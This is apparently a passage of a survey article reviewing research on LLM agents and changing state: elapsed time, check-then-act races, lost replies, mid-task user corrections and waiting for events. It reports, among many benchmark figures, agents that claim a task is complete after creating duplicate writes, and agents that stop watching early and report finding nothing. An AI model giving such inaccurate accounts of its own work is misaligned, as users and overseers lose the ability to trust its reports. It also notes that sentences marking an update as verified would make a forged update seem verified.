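Each conversation comes in three versions that differ only in how much time passes before the last question. The length of a long gap depends on the subject and is much shorter for share trading than for published regulations. At least five people judged each version to decide whether the agent should call a tool again. Cheng and colleagues kept only the 3,016 cases where the judges clearly agreed.

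They scored 18 models with

$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}(c + d),$$

where $c$ is the share of cases in which people wanted a tool call and the model made one, and $d$ is the share in which people wanted a direct answer and the model didn't call a tool. A model that always calls a tool has $c = 1$ and $d = 0$, so it scores 50%, the same as guessing.

Without timestamps on the messages, the models had no way to know how much time had passed, and the best one scored just over 55%. With timestamps, OpenAI's models and some of the larger Qwen3 models improved, but none scored above 65%. Stating the elapsed time directly, so that the models didn't need to calculate it, made little further difference.

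Timestamps made most models call tools more often in both kinds of case, which reduced the first error but increased the second. The models also called tools more often in longer conversations, with or without timestamps, possibly because they were using the number of messages as a rough substitute for elapsed time.

Longer reasoning hardly helped the Qwen3 models, which had information about time but seldom used it in their decisions. Fewer than 4% of their reasoning texts contained a timestamp, and no more than about 16% contained any word related to time.

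A general instruction to be aware of elapsed time had almost no effect. More detailed instructions, with examples of when to call a tool again, helped o3 and o4-mini considerably but did little for most other models. Training worked much better. Cheng and colleagues used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses to favour the one that people preferred. Every model they trained improved greatly on scenarios kept out of the training set.

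The study trained only open models with up to 8 billion parameters, and all the models it included date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. TicToc measures agreement with people's expectations rather than correct results. Nothing behind the conversations changes, and a model that makes an unexpected call gets no credit even if the call would have turned up something new in real life.

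### Is an unannounced change fair?

It can seem unfair to penalize Opus 5 for booking the clinic without rechecking its location. Nobody told it that the clinic might move, and a person who had just read the location would probably have done the same.

The objection is a good one if the score is meant to measure care or obedience. *EnvOS* accepts much of it, and stresses that a failure without extra information doesn't show that the agent ignored an update it knew about. It requires the agent only to make the right booking, not to revisit the record. In the nine insurance runs in which Sonnet 5 used an old limit, it had last opened the policy page between 34 and 98 seconds before approving the claim. Few people would expect a reimbursement limit to change in that time. An agent that reread every page before every step would do well on this test, but it would repeatedly make TicToc's second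 error.

The objection is weaker where the agent had a reason to check. The insurance instructions require the agent to use the limit in force at the moment of approval and include a warning that the approval is final. Rechecking the policy takes only a few of the 40 actions, and Opus 5 did so every time. In the clinic task, the reminder included a link and an instruction to verify the session, yet the agent booked the old location in 14 of 16 runs.

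The booking is also wrong for the patient, whether or not the agent was at fault. Anyone trying to prevent such bookings can read the score as a measure of the agent and the portal together, and the portal may be easier to fix. Displaying the current location at confirmation nearly eliminated the failures. A portal could also refuse any booking based on an old version of the record, which would protect the patient even if the agent never rechecked the record.

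A fairer test of the agent's judgement would combine the two approaches by changing real records and asking people beforehand whether they would have checked again. *EnvOS* had no human participants, so there is no human score to compare with Opus 5's 0 out of 16.

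## The gap between checking a record and changing it

A booking portal can refuse a booking that relies on an old version of a clinic's record only if it compares versions at the moment it writes. If it compares them a second earlier, the record can still change before the write. Computer-security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) race, in which a program acts on a condition that was true when checked but no longer is.

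In the classic example, a program with special privileges checks that a user may open the file with a certain name, then opens whatever file has that name. Between the two steps, someone can make the name refer to a different file. Operating systems let the program prevent this by getting a reference to one file at the start and using it throughout, or by using a single operation that both checks and acts.

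Agents make the gap much longer. A browser agent reads a page, waits for the model to reason, and then clicks. The page's scripts, timers and adverts keep running during the wait. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts one round of reasoning at 5 to 15 seconds. The browser treats the agent's click like any other input and has no general command for "click Buy only if the price is still below 600 dollars".

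Research on this race in agents is recent. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey from July, lists only two papers on it.

### Counting tasks that leave a gap

The earlier of the two, *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025), introduced TOCTOU-Bench. Lilienthal and Hong started with 97 tasks from AgentDojo, which simulates banking, travel, Slack and office tools. They kept 66 after removing tasks about prompt injection (hidden instructions meant to hijack an agent) and tasks with only one tool call, since a race needs both a check and a later use.

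Lilienthal and Hong then labelled the tasks by hand. They counted a task as vulnerable if its reference solution read something, such as a calendar, and a later call relied on it staying the same. By this rule, 56 of the 66 tasks were vulnerable. The label means that a race is possible, which is true of most tasks that read before they write. They don't report any runs in which a calendar or file actually changed between the two calls, so the 56 isn't a failure rate.

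They tried three defences, with GPT-4o as the agent's model:

- Rewriting the user's request to discourage separate checking and acting reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. The requests were already so specific that they left the agent few other ways to do the task.
- A monitor stopped the agent when it was about to make a risky pair of calls. GPT-4o had decided in advance which pairs were risky, using only the tools' descriptions. The monitor caught 25% of the vulnerable reference solutions and 14% of the vulnerable plans that the agent produced.
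- Combining two calls into one tool cut the average time between them from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 in the Slack tasks, because the model no longer had to interpret the first result before making the second call.

With all three in place, the share of runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. This is hard to reconcile with the hand labels, which marked 55 of 66 plans (83%) as vulnerable. The 12% probably counts only the cases the monitor caught, since 8 cases would be 12% of the 66 tasks and 14% of the 56 vulnerable ones, which matches the monitor's detection rate. If so, both the 12% and the 8% leave out most of the vulnerable runs.

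Combining calls is the most convincing of the three, but it works only for checks that a programmer can write in advance. If the agent has to interpret an email before acting, the model has to run between the two calls.

### Checking the page just before the click

Jiang and colleagues built nine web pages that change after the agent has looked at them, and added five cases on real sites, including a shared Google Sheet and rotating adverts on eBay and Amazon. In one constructed case, the agent should buy a plane ticket only if it costs $600 or less. The price rises from $500 to $700 while the agent is planning, and the purchase page doesn't show the new price.

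All ten open-source agents in the test failed every case with changing data or an expiring code. Seven also failed every case in which the layout changed. The other three identified their targets as page elements instead of screen positions, so they could still find a button after it moved. This didn't help with the ticket, because only the price changed and the button stayed in place.

Some of the real cases are harsh. On Yahoo Finance, for example, the agent has to report a share price that updates every few seconds, and it fails if the price has changed by the time it answers. An agent that thinks for ten seconds will almost always fail, but few users would mind a price that is ten seconds old.

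The proposed remedy runs alongside the model. Once the agent has read the page, two monitors built into the browser start recording. One records changes to the page's text and structure, and the other records changes in the size of its visible elements. Just before the agent acts, the software checks both records. If either shows a change, the software cancels the action and alerts the user.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on one of the ten agents, running each of the 14 cases ten times and counting a case as a failure if any run went wrong. Without the check, all 14 cases failed, and a prompt telling the agent to be careful about page updates made no difference. With the check, no case failed. The check added less than 0.05 seconds to each step.

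These results are counts of wrong actions prevented, not of tasks completed. Cancelling the submission of an expired login code prevents a wrong action, but the user still isn't logged in.

The check also leaves a gap of about 0.13 seconds before the action takes effect. Suppose the agent's planning time varies evenly between 10 and 15 seconds. The chance that a page change set for a fixed moment falls into the remaining gap is then at most

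$$\frac{0.13}{15 - 10} = 2.6\%.$$

In practice, the agent acted wrongly less often. Jiang and colleagues found that it did so in 2 of 1,000 trials with a change at a fixed time and 3 of 1,000 with a change at a random time. They suggest that browsers could close the gap completely by letting an agent submit a click with a condition, and carrying out the click only if the condition still holds.

Needless cancellations may be a bigger problem on ordinary sites. The monitors ignore some cosmetic changes, such as background colours, but Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a refreshed advert can still cancel an unrelated action. They don't measure how often this happens.

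### A changed record can still be safe to act on

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) measures this opposite error in agents that manage computer systems. Its 16 simulated tasks include restarting failed jobs, deleting unused files and granting access. The simulation pairs harmful changes with harmless ones that look similar. It saves each write the model proposes and replays it under every kind of check, so any difference in the outcome comes from the check.

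In one task, the agent has to promote a snapshot, which means making a saved copy of some data the official one. When the agent reads the record, the snapshot has passed validation, nobody has promoted it yet, policy allows the promotion, and the record is at version 1. One of three things then happens before the write:

| What happens before the write | Version | Is promotion still safe? | Version check | Condition check |
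|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation fails | 2 | No | Blocks | Blocks |
| Someone updates an audit note | 2 | Yes | Blocks | Allows |
| A log confirms that no earlier promotion went through | 1 | Yes | Allows | Allows |

A version check allows the write only if the version number hasn't changed since the agent read the record. It treats the audit note and the failed validation the same way, because both raise the number to 2. A condition check instead tests whether the snapshot has passed validation, policy allows the promotion, the data is intact, and nobody has already promoted the snapshot.

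Zheng and colleagues also include a global check, which blocks the write if anything has changed, even outside the record. The next table comes from a test that forced every change to happen in the gap before the write.

| Check | Harmful writes admitted | Harmless writes blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| Global check | 0% | 100% |
| Version check | 0% | 80% |
| Condition check | 0% | 0% |
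| Check made as a separate step before the write | 100% | 0% |

The version check blocked all 1,280 harmless writes where the record had changed and none of the 320 where it hadn't, so the 80% figure depends on the mix of cases.

Blocking harmless writes leaves work undone. In the main experiment, with three small models, agents completed 73.3% of tasks safely under the condition check, 41.7% under the version check and 34.1% under the global check. With no check, they completed 56.2%, but 39.3% of their writes were unsafe.

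The check has to be part of the write because the record can change between the two. In the last row of the table, a separate check passes, the record changes, and the harmful write goes through. Separate checks did much better when the timing was left to chance. In a test with 16 programs writing at once and a gap of 0.3 seconds, 24.2% of unchecked writes were unsafe, compared with none of 400 when the software checked just before writing. The remaining gap between check and write was probably well under a millisecond, so the record rarely changed during it. A separate check is therefore worth having where nothing better is available, as in Jiang and colleagues' browser, but it can't rule out the race.

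A version check can also fail if the model has to supply the version number. In that setup, Phi-4-mini got unsafe writes past the check in 14.7% of cases and the other two models never did, for an average of 4.9%. When the software tracked the number instead, no model got an unsafe write past the check.

### When the write succeeds but the reply is lost

An agent can also be wrong about its own last action. Suppose it sends a payment request, the service charges the card, and the reply gets lost. The agent sees a timeout, as it would if the request had never arrived. *RetryBench* (2026), a test of when agents should retry, adds a third case, in which the request is still being processed. Sending the payment again completes the task if the first request never arrived, but charges the customer twice in the other two cases.

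The obvious way to avoid duplicate actions is to check whether the first attempt worked before retrying. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes software that does this for the agent. After a timeout, the software checks whether the intended result exists, retries if it doesn't, and waits if the check is inconclusive. The paper reports significantly fewer duplicates and a similar rate of completed tasks. But the comparison agent was instructed to retry without checking, so an agent that already checks would probably gain less.

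Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, shows that checking for a write before retrying it often fails to prevent duplicates when the first request is still on its way. The study covers nine models and 25,930 runs on simulated services for tasks such as billing, email and software releases. When the service had finished the write and only the reply was lost, the strongest models created a duplicate in 0.5% of runs, because they checked before retrying, compared with 18% for weaker models. When the request was still on its way, the strongest models duplicated the write in 56% of runs. They checked, found nothing and sent the request again, and then both requests took effect.

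Li proves that no amount of checking can solve this without a known limit on the delay. Consider an agent that always completes the task within $T$ seconds when the first request has been lost for good. To do so, it must send the request again within that time. Now suppose the first request isn't lost but arrives after a delay

$$\delta > T + \lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is the time before a completed write shows up in a search. Until the agent resends, everything it can observe is the same as if the request had been lost. It therefore resends, and the write happens twice.

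Waiting longer helps if the service guarantees a maximum delay, but few do. In one of Li's tests, delays ranged from 40 seconds to 2 hours, and even an hour of waiting per run worked less well than an idempotency key, a label that the agent sends with its request. The service carries out a request with a given label at most once and returns the original result if the label arrives again. When every write accepted a key, agents used one 98% of the time, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4% of runs. The remaining duplicates all came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or changed it on a retry. When software attached the keys automatically, every write happened exactly once in 99% of runs.

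A condition check can also prevent some duplicates. Zheng and colleagues' version includes the condition that the action hasn't already taken effect. When they removed it, 25% of the risky writes that followed a lost reply went through as duplicates. If the original request and the retry both carry this condition, and the service tests it as it writes, whichever arrives second will fail, even if the original was delayed. This works well for promoting a snapshot, which should happen only once, but less well for payments. A customer may want to make two identical payments, and only a key can distinguish the second payment from a repeated request.

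The agent is also unlikely to notice the duplicates that get through, so someone else has to. In 90% of Li's runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

### Which failures a guard can repair

Larger models did no better than small ones when nothing checked their writes. Gemma4-31B and Gemma4-8B both made unsafe writes in 41.7% of Zheng and colleagues' cases. A harmful change occurred in the same share of cases, 480 out of 1,152, so both models went ahead every time. Asking Gemma4-8B to consider outdated information didn't change its figure. The test is a little unfair to the models, because they had to propose a write without a chance to read the record again. But even if a model rereads the record, it can change again before the write, and only a check inside the write deals with that.

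A condition check catches only the hazards that its conditions cover. When Zheng and colleagues deleted the condition that policy must allow the action, the check missed every harmful policy change. It also missed all five hazards they tried that the original list didn't cover, such as a job that exceeds its quota because other work has used up the capacity since the agent looked. A version check needs no such list, so it is safer for records that seldom change or for actions that can't be undone, provided that the hazard shows up as a change to the record itself.

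When the version check blocks a write, it also gives the agent little help in deciding what to do next. The agent reads the record again and gets the new version number, so its second attempt can pass the check even if the action is still unsafe. In the main experiment, agents tried again after 44.2% of blocks, and 31.9% of those attempts were unsafe, often because the second reading came from an out-of-date source.

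Agents were much less likely to propose a repeat write when the refusal was more informative. When a write had succeeded but its reply was lost, agents proposed the same write again 47.8% of the time after a version check blocked them and they reread a copy of the record. This fell to 7.7% when a condition check refused the write, and to 1.9% when the refusal named the condition that had failed. The models in this test were all small, so larger ones might need less help.

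Stopping the wrong write doesn't complete the user's task. If the plane ticket now costs 700 dollars, a guard can prevent the purchase, but the agent still has to look for another flight or ask the user whether 700 is acceptable.

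## Users who change the task partway through

A user asked whether $700 is still acceptable for a flight may reply that she now wants to travel on another day. She states the change, so the agent doesn't have to discover it, but it does have to work out how much of what it has already learned and done still applies. Her seat preference probably does, the list of Tuesday flights doesn't, and a hotel the agent has already booked may need new dates.

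InterruptBench, the benchmark in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tests how agents handle users who change the task partway through. It uses 165 web tasks from WebArena-Lite, a human-checked subset of WebArena. The tasks cover five sites: a forum, a code-hosting site, a content manager, a shop and a street map.

### How InterruptBench changes a request

The developers had Claude Opus 4.5 split each task into an opening request and a later message, in three different ways:

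- Addition: the opening request leaves out a detail, and the message supplies it.
- Revision: the opening request contains a mistake, and the message corrects it.
- Retraction: the opening request includes an extra condition, and the message withdraws it.

The opening request and the message always add up to the original task, so the original answer key still works. The message also has to sound natural and change the correct answer. The developers reviewed all the messages by hand.

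The software first runs the agent on the opening request alone and counts its actions. It then replays the first 60% of those actions (six out of ten, for example), inserts the message and lets the agent continue. The website stays as the agent left it.

### A journey that starts somewhere else

In one addition task, the user asks how walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University compare. The agent opens the map's directions page, enters downtown Pittsburgh as the starting point and clicks "Go". The user then adds that the journey should start from a place called Randyland.

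| What the agent has already done | What it should do after the message |
|---|---|
| Opened the directions page | Keep it open |
| Entered the university as the destination | Keep it |
| Entered downtown as the starting point | Replace it with Randyland |
| Clicked "Go" to calculate a route | Repeat this for the new starting point |
| Read any travel times | Discard them and read the new ones |

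In a failed run, the agent acknowledged the message but left the old starting point in the form, so it compared times for the wrong journey. In a successful run, it updated the starting point, recalculated the routes and reported the difference in times.

Looking up a route has no lasting effect, so nothing in this task needs undoing. Suppose instead that the agent has already ordered a blue jacket when the user asks for a green one. It can keep the delivery address, but it has to cancel the blue order and place a new one, because stopping the agent doesn't undo the first order. In *Richard* (2026), a voice assistant that runs long tasks in the background, cancelling a task does not reverse changes the task has already made in outside services.

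A guard that checks each write, like those in the previous section, won't help with the blue jacket either. *Do Not Restart* (2026), which studies how one model takes over another's unfinished work, points out that such checks can reject a wrong action but can't detect a necessary one that the agent never proposes. An agent that orders the green jacket without cancelling the blue one passes every check, and the user receives both.

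InterruptBench provides little evidence about how well agents undo earlier actions, because its messages are meant to add information without invalidating earlier progress. A grading program that checks only for the correct order may also miss a wrong order that the agent left in place.

### Success by model and kind of change

The table shows the percentage of the 165 tasks that each model completed. The figure in brackets is for an agent that never received the message but had to meet the corrected request anyway.

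| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55 (13) | 54 (2) | 52 (30) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44 (13) | 41 (4) | 39 (26) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38 (8) | 37 (5) | 38 (18) |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30 (12) | 26 (2) | 30 (16) |
| Qwen3 | 27 (8) | 26 (1) | 28 (20) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22 (8) | 18 (2) | 19 (13) |

All six models clearly used the messages, but even Opus failed almost half the tasks. It is unclear how many of those failures came from the interruption, because the experiment has no runs in which the agent gets the corrected request at the start. Some tasks may have been too hard even without the interruption. The models also date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

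The retraction scores are the hardest to interpret. Opus completed 50 of the 165 retraction tasks without receiving the user's message, but it should have failed almost all of them if every message changed the right answer. Many of the extra conditions probably made no difference, or the agent ignored them. Revision is a cleaner test, since the models hardly ever succeeded without the message.

Receiving a message occasionally seemed to hurt performance. Mistral failed ten retraction tasks when it received a message, even though it had completed the same tasks without one. Some of these failures may be ordinary variation between runs.

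Needless restarts don't seem to be common among successful runs. When a model completed an addition task both with and without the message, it took slightly fewer actions with the message. Most successes came within about ten actions of the message. Models wasted effort mainly on tasks they failed either way, where Haiku generated an average of 2,624 more tokens after being interrupted and Opus 351 more.

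Opus needed 12 actions per retraction task with the message, compared with 20 without it. Without the message, the agent was working on an over-restrictive request and may have spent many actions looking for something that didn't exist, so the lower count doesn't mean that interruptions take little effort to handle.

### Earlier, later and repeated messages

The developers also varied when the message arrived. Opus completed 47% of tasks when it came 20% of the way through the run and 57% when it came 80% of the way through, while Sonnet fell from 47% to 42%. The developers conclude that large models can reuse the work they did before a late message, whereas smaller models keep relying on old assumptions.

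The evidence for the claim about smaller models is weak because some of the results appear to be copying errors. Haiku's scores at the 40%, 60% and 80% points match DeepSeek's exactly on all five sites, and Mistral's at 80% match Qwen's. The overall score that Haiku and DeepSeek share at the 60% point, 27.9%, is close to DeepSeek's scores in the main experiment and far below Haiku's, so the duplicated figures probably belong to DeepSeek. DeepSeek's decline from 30% to 24% is a difference of ten tasks.

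In another experiment, the user completed the opening request with up to three messages sent during the task, which could mix additions, revisions and retractions. Opus completed 5% of tasks with no messages, 21% with one, 36% with two and 42% with three. The score rose because each message supplied missing information. Opus scored higher, 52% to 55%, when a single message completed the request. Combining three changes therefore seems harder than handling one, though the requests in the two experiments differ.

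### Interrupting a model while it reasons

InterruptBench delivers its messages between actions. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, insert them in the middle of a single stretch of reasoning. Without an interruption, a model $M$ turns a question $q$ into reasoning $r$ and an answer $a$. Wu and colleagues cut the reasoning at a fraction $X$ of its full length, add some text $i$ and let the model continue:

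$$M(q) \mapsto (r, a), \qquad M(q, r_{:X}, i) \mapsto (r', a').$$

Here $r_{:X}$ is the reasoning before the cut, and $r'$ and $a'$ are the new reasoning and answer. The experiments used cuts from 10% to 90% on maths and programming problems, mainly with Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral Small 1.2. Text was inserted to end the reasoning, ask the model to hurry, or change the problem.

Ending the reasoning early generally lowered accuracy, but it didn't always save time. On hard problems, the models sometimes continued reasoning inside the answer, which could become ten times longer than usual. In programming tasks, they often did this in code comments.

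Asking the models to hurry barely lowered accuracy on easy problems but cut it by up to 30% on hard ones. Much of that loss came from what Wu and colleagues call panic, in which the model stops reasoning almost at once. In one lottery problem, GPT-OSS had already worked out that 115 of the 210 possible draws win a prize, one of which wins the grand prize. The chance that a winner has the grand prize is therefore 1 in 115, but the model answered 1 in 105 after it was asked to hurry.

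Changing the problem caused the largest drops, of up to 60% when the change came late. The models often questioned whether the correction was real and went back to the original problem, even though they had been instructed to expect updates. In one programming task, the correction raised the minimum allowed score from 0 to 1. The model quoted both versions and kept returning to the conflict between them. Qwen3 and Magistral did this far more than GPT-OSS.

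Adding a few sentences in the model's own voice, saying it had verified that the update came from the user, solved the problem on the two easier maths sets. It helped less on competition maths and programming. With this wording, continuing usually took fewer tokens than starting again. The remedy is safe only if the harness can reliably identify who sent the update, because the same sentences would make a forged update seem verified.

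Wu and colleagues, who suggest training models on simulated interruptions, tested models on single questions rather than testing agents with tools, so an agent that can reread the request may cope better. The game experiments by Schneider and colleagues, who added new states during reasoning, give some reason to expect that such training would help.

### New goals in a conversation

Customers often make a new request without correcting the old one. *AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 315 customer-service tasks for a bank, an airline and a shop. In one banking task, a simulated customer asks the agent to unlock a card and then wants to dispute a $149.99 charge.

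A change of goal counts as "recovered" if the agent acknowledges it and doesn't transfer the customer to a human, even if the agent doesn't achieve the new goal. The task score is a weighted average of scores for taking the right actions, following the rules and giving the customer the right information. The table covers the newly written airline and retail tasks.

| Tasks | Model | Changes recovered | Task score | Redundant tool calls |
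|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-4o | 92.2% | 59.5% | 13.5% |
| Airline | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79.2% | 69.9% | 24.1% |
| Airline | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.6% | 40.0% | 14.5% |
| Retail | GPT-4o | 88.0% | 50.7% | 89.1% |
| Retail | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89.5% | 79.6% | 65.4% |
| Retail | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.5% | 51.3% | 66.5% |

Gemini missed about half the changes, often because it kept following its previous plan for several turns. GPT-4o acknowledged more changes than Claude in the airline tasks but had a lower task score, so acknowledging a new goal is not enough to achieve it.

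Some of the high redundancy in retail may not be wasted work. Rana and colleagues count a call as redundant if it repeats an identical call within three turns or exceeds a limit of two calls to the same function. An agent that looks up three different products could therefore exceed the limit without repeating a lookup.

These changes also disrupt the agent less than those in InterruptBench. The simulated customer often waits until the agent has finished something useful or has asked whether there is anything else, and usually states the new goal explicitly. The agent seldom has to repair half-finished work.

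Sometimes the user interrupts and the agent should then continue the original task. *Joi-Bench-Task* (2026) interrupts voice agents while they are reporting results. On average, five agents resumed the report in 74% of cases after a pause, but in only 49% after the user asked a question, even though their instructions required them to resume. Every agent answered the question. They also had trouble keeping track of which results they had already read out.

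### Picking up half-finished work

One way to handle a user's change of mind is to stop the agent and start another on the half-finished work. The second agent has to find out what the first one did. *ContinuityBench*, a framework from 2026, interrupts agents on three existing benchmarks and resumes each task from its current state. With GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, average success fell from 41.7% without interruption to 28.0% with it. Unlike InterruptBench, ContinuityBench also runs the same tasks uninterrupted, so it better measures how much interruption lowers success.

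The resumed agent received no history, a structured summary, or the summary plus a full list of earlier actions. The summary alone beat the fuller version in 11 of 18 settings. That isn't much evidence that less context is better. If the two were equally good and the settings independent, the chance of a split at least this uneven would be

$$2\sum_{k=11}^{18}\binom{18}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{18} \approx 0.48.$$

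In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) measured how much work an agent has to repeat when it takes over another agent's unfinished task. They interrupted a coding agent on 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified after its first edit, its first test result, or its first edit following a failed test, which gave 181 stopping points. At each one, three models took over the same files with different records of the earlier work. The table shows the percentage of takeovers that ended with a correct fix and the median number of events, counting both agent actions and tool responses.

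| Second agent | Files only | Full log | Structured notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 46.4%, 99 events | 52.5%, 41 events | 50.8%, 55 events |
| Gemma 4 31B | 42.5%, 49 events | 49.2%, 21 events | 43.6%, 39 events |
| Devstral Small 2 | 34.3%, 175 events | 49.2%, 73 events | 44.8%, 125 events |

A record of the earlier work saved a lot of effort but raised success less consistently. The full log gave the best results for all three models, but it made the opening prompt almost nine times as long as it was with the structured notes. Files alone were especially hard to work from after a failed test because they don't show what the first agent tried or why it changed the code.

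In 61 of the 181 cases, the first agent had already fixed the bug, so the second only had to avoid breaking the fix. With files alone, Devstral broke at least 14 of these fixes. It ended with a correct fix in 62 cases, but in at least 15 of those the bug had still needed fixing, so at most 47 of the 61 original fixes survived.

In these experiments the goal stays the same, so all correct work is worth keeping. After a change of goal, the second agent also has to know which finished work belongs to the abandoned request, and neither experiment tests that. A new request also does not cancel every earlier commitment. *DelegateEval* (2026), a framework for judging agents that serve outside clients, treats existing commitments as in force unless someone with the authority to change them does so.

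### Who decides when the agent sees the message

The harness usually determines when the agent sees a user's new message. InterruptBench's harness inserts the message between two actions, so the agent sees it before choosing the next one. Gaia2 handles notifications the same way. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes software for running scientific agents. Users can write to a busy agent at any time, but the software puts their messages in a strict queue.

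A message that waits in a queue can arrive too late to be useful. If the user asks for a green jacket instead of a blue one while the model is reasoning, the model may order the blue one before it receives the message. The harness could interrupt the reasoning, as Wu and colleagues did, but they found that providers of closed models don't allow this. The harness could also hold back any purchase while a message is unread, which needs no access to the model's reasoning. InterruptBench can't measure the benefit of either approach, because its messages never arrive while the model is reasoning or an action is in progress.

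The timing is also artificial because InterruptBench sends the message once the agent has completed 60% of its first run, whatever it is doing at that moment. A real user watching the map might have objected as soon as the agent typed "downtown", or only after seeing the final answer. Each model also takes its own route through a task, so models are in different states when they receive the same message.

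The messages, too, are more helpful than many real ones. They are clear, correct and meant to change what the agent does, so an agent loses nothing by acting on every one. Real users also think aloud, contradict themselves and make remarks that require no change. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only single, well-defined interruptions, and Rana and colleagues acknowledge that they left out unspoken and conflicting goals. All three benchmarks use messages scripted or generated for the test, so their scores are better evidence of whether an agent can apply a clear correction than of how often it would satisfy a user who changes her mind.

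## Waiting for something to happen

A user who changes her mind sends the agent a message, but the agent often has to watch for other changes itself. For example, if a user wants to apply for the next job that mentions Kubernetes, the agent may have to watch a jobs page for hours, and it can't make the job appear sooner.

An agent can fail at waiting in three ways. If it checks too often, it uses a model call each time and fills its context with screenshots of an unchanged page. If it checks too rarely, it reacts late. If it assumes the event has already happened, it acts on something that isn't there yet.

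*SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tests agents' ability to wait, using 100 tasks on ten imitation websites, including an email service, a calendar and a share-trading site. Each site replays a scripted series of events in real time. Unlike the agent in Gaia2's cab task, which has three minutes to wait, these agents have no set waiting time and no notification to wake them.

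Each task lasts up to ten minutes. In 80 of them, the event the agent is waiting for comes at a random moment. Of these, 38 only require the agent to watch and report, for example when a software project reaches 2,000 stars, and 42 also require some action, such as opening each conversation to look for an attachment. In the other 20 the event never happens, and the agent should keep watching until the end. Without those 20, an agent could pass every watch-and-report task by waiting nine and a half minutes and then claiming to have seen the event.

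### Two ways to wait

Maldaner and colleagues gave the same agent one of two tools. The first, "sleep", pauses the agent for as many seconds as it chooses. The agent then gets a new screenshot and decides what to do, so every check is a full step for the model and adds to its context.

With the second tool, "wait for", the agent describes a condition, such as "a new email to arrive", and sets a time limit. The software then takes over:

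1. It saves the text of the page.
2. Once a second, it compares the current text with the saved text.
3. If it finds a change that the model hasn't judged yet, it asks the model whether the change meets the condition.
4. It returns control to the agent when the answer is yes, or after a final check when time runs out.

The software waits at least ten seconds between queries to the model, and up to a minute on a busy page. It also reloads the page every few minutes, because some pages don't update by themselves.

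This tool therefore checks the page more often than an agent that sleeps between checks. It uses less compute because comparing two pieces of text doesn't need a model, and a long wait adds only one result to the agent's context.

### What a check costs

Suppose an agent checks a page every $d$ seconds for $T$ seconds, and the event is equally likely to happen at any moment. If the event doesn't happen until the end, the agent makes $n = T/d$ checks. On average, the agent detects the event $d/2$ seconds after it happens.

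The number of tokens can grow much faster than the number of checks. If each check adds $k$ tokens to the context, and the harness sends the whole context to the model every time, the model reads

$$k(1 + 2 + \dots + n) = \frac{k\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens in total. The table compares two intervals over ten minutes, with $k = 1{,}000$.

| Interval | Checks | Average delay | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|---|
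| 10 seconds | 60 | 5 s | 1,830,000 |
| 60 seconds | 10 | 30 s | 55,000 |

Checking six times as often saves 25 seconds on average but makes the model read 33 times as many tokens. A harness that drops old screenshots would reduce the difference in tokens. The 25 seconds could be worth the extra money if the agent is watching a share price, but would hardly matter if it is waiting for a job advert.

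### Success, cost and reaction time

Maldaner and colleagues tested three models on the ten-minute tasks. They then ran GPT-5.4 again with the same events spread over 40 minutes. They measured reaction time from the event to the agent's report, counting only successful tasks.

| Model and task length | Tool | Tasks completed | Median cost per task | Median reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, 10 min | Wait for | 75% | $0.23 | 51.7 s |
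| GPT-5.4, 10 min | Sleep | 68% | $1.17 | 42.3 s |
| GPT-4o, 10 min | Wait for | 48% | $0.13 | 22.8 s |
| GPT-4o, 10 min | Sleep | 46% | $0.29 | 48.6 s |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, 10 min | Wait for | 48% | $0.01 | 60.1 s |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, 10 min | Sleep | 49% | $0.02 | 123.8 s |
| GPT-5.4, 40 min | Wait for | 69% | $0.48 | 54.8 s |
| GPT-5.4, 40 min | Sleep | 56% | $4.65 | 38.9 s |

The clearest difference is in cost. When the tasks became four times as long, GPT-5.4's median cost rose about fourfold with "sleep" but only doubled with "wait for". This is partly because the agents used "sleep" badly, usually sleeping for only five to ten seconds at a time or not at all. An agent that had to sleep for a full minute would probably have cost much less, so these results don't show how well simple polling could do.

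Such short sleeps did little to speed up reactions. A ten-second interval should add about five seconds of delay, yet GPT-5.4's median reaction time was 42.3 seconds. The model probably spent most of the remaining time reading screenshots, choosing actions and filling in the report form. GPT-4o's fast reactions with "wait for" are partly misleading because it completed very few of the tasks that required action, and those tasks tend to take longer.

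The evidence on success rates is weaker. With 100 tasks per setting, a gap of 7 percentage points could easily be chance, and even the 13-point gap on the longer tasks is borderline. The overall scores also make weak agents look better than they are, because an agent that never reported anything would score 20%. GPT-4o with "sleep" got 20 of its 46 successes from tasks in which nothing happened.

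When GPT-5.4 used "sleep", it stopped early in six of the 20 tasks in which no event occurred, compared with one when it used "wait for". In some runs it reported that it had checked and found nothing, as if the user had asked only about the present. Most of its failures on the 40-minute tasks also came from stopping before the event. The "wait for" tool makes early stopping less likely because it returns control to the agent only when the condition is met or the time limit passes, though agents using it missed slightly more events.

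All three models did better with "sleep" than with "wait for" on the tasks that required action. GPT-5.4 completed 60% of them with "sleep" and 50% with "wait for". One likely reason is that "wait for" watches only the page the agent has open. If an attachment is visible only inside a conversation, an agent watching the list of conversations won't see it.

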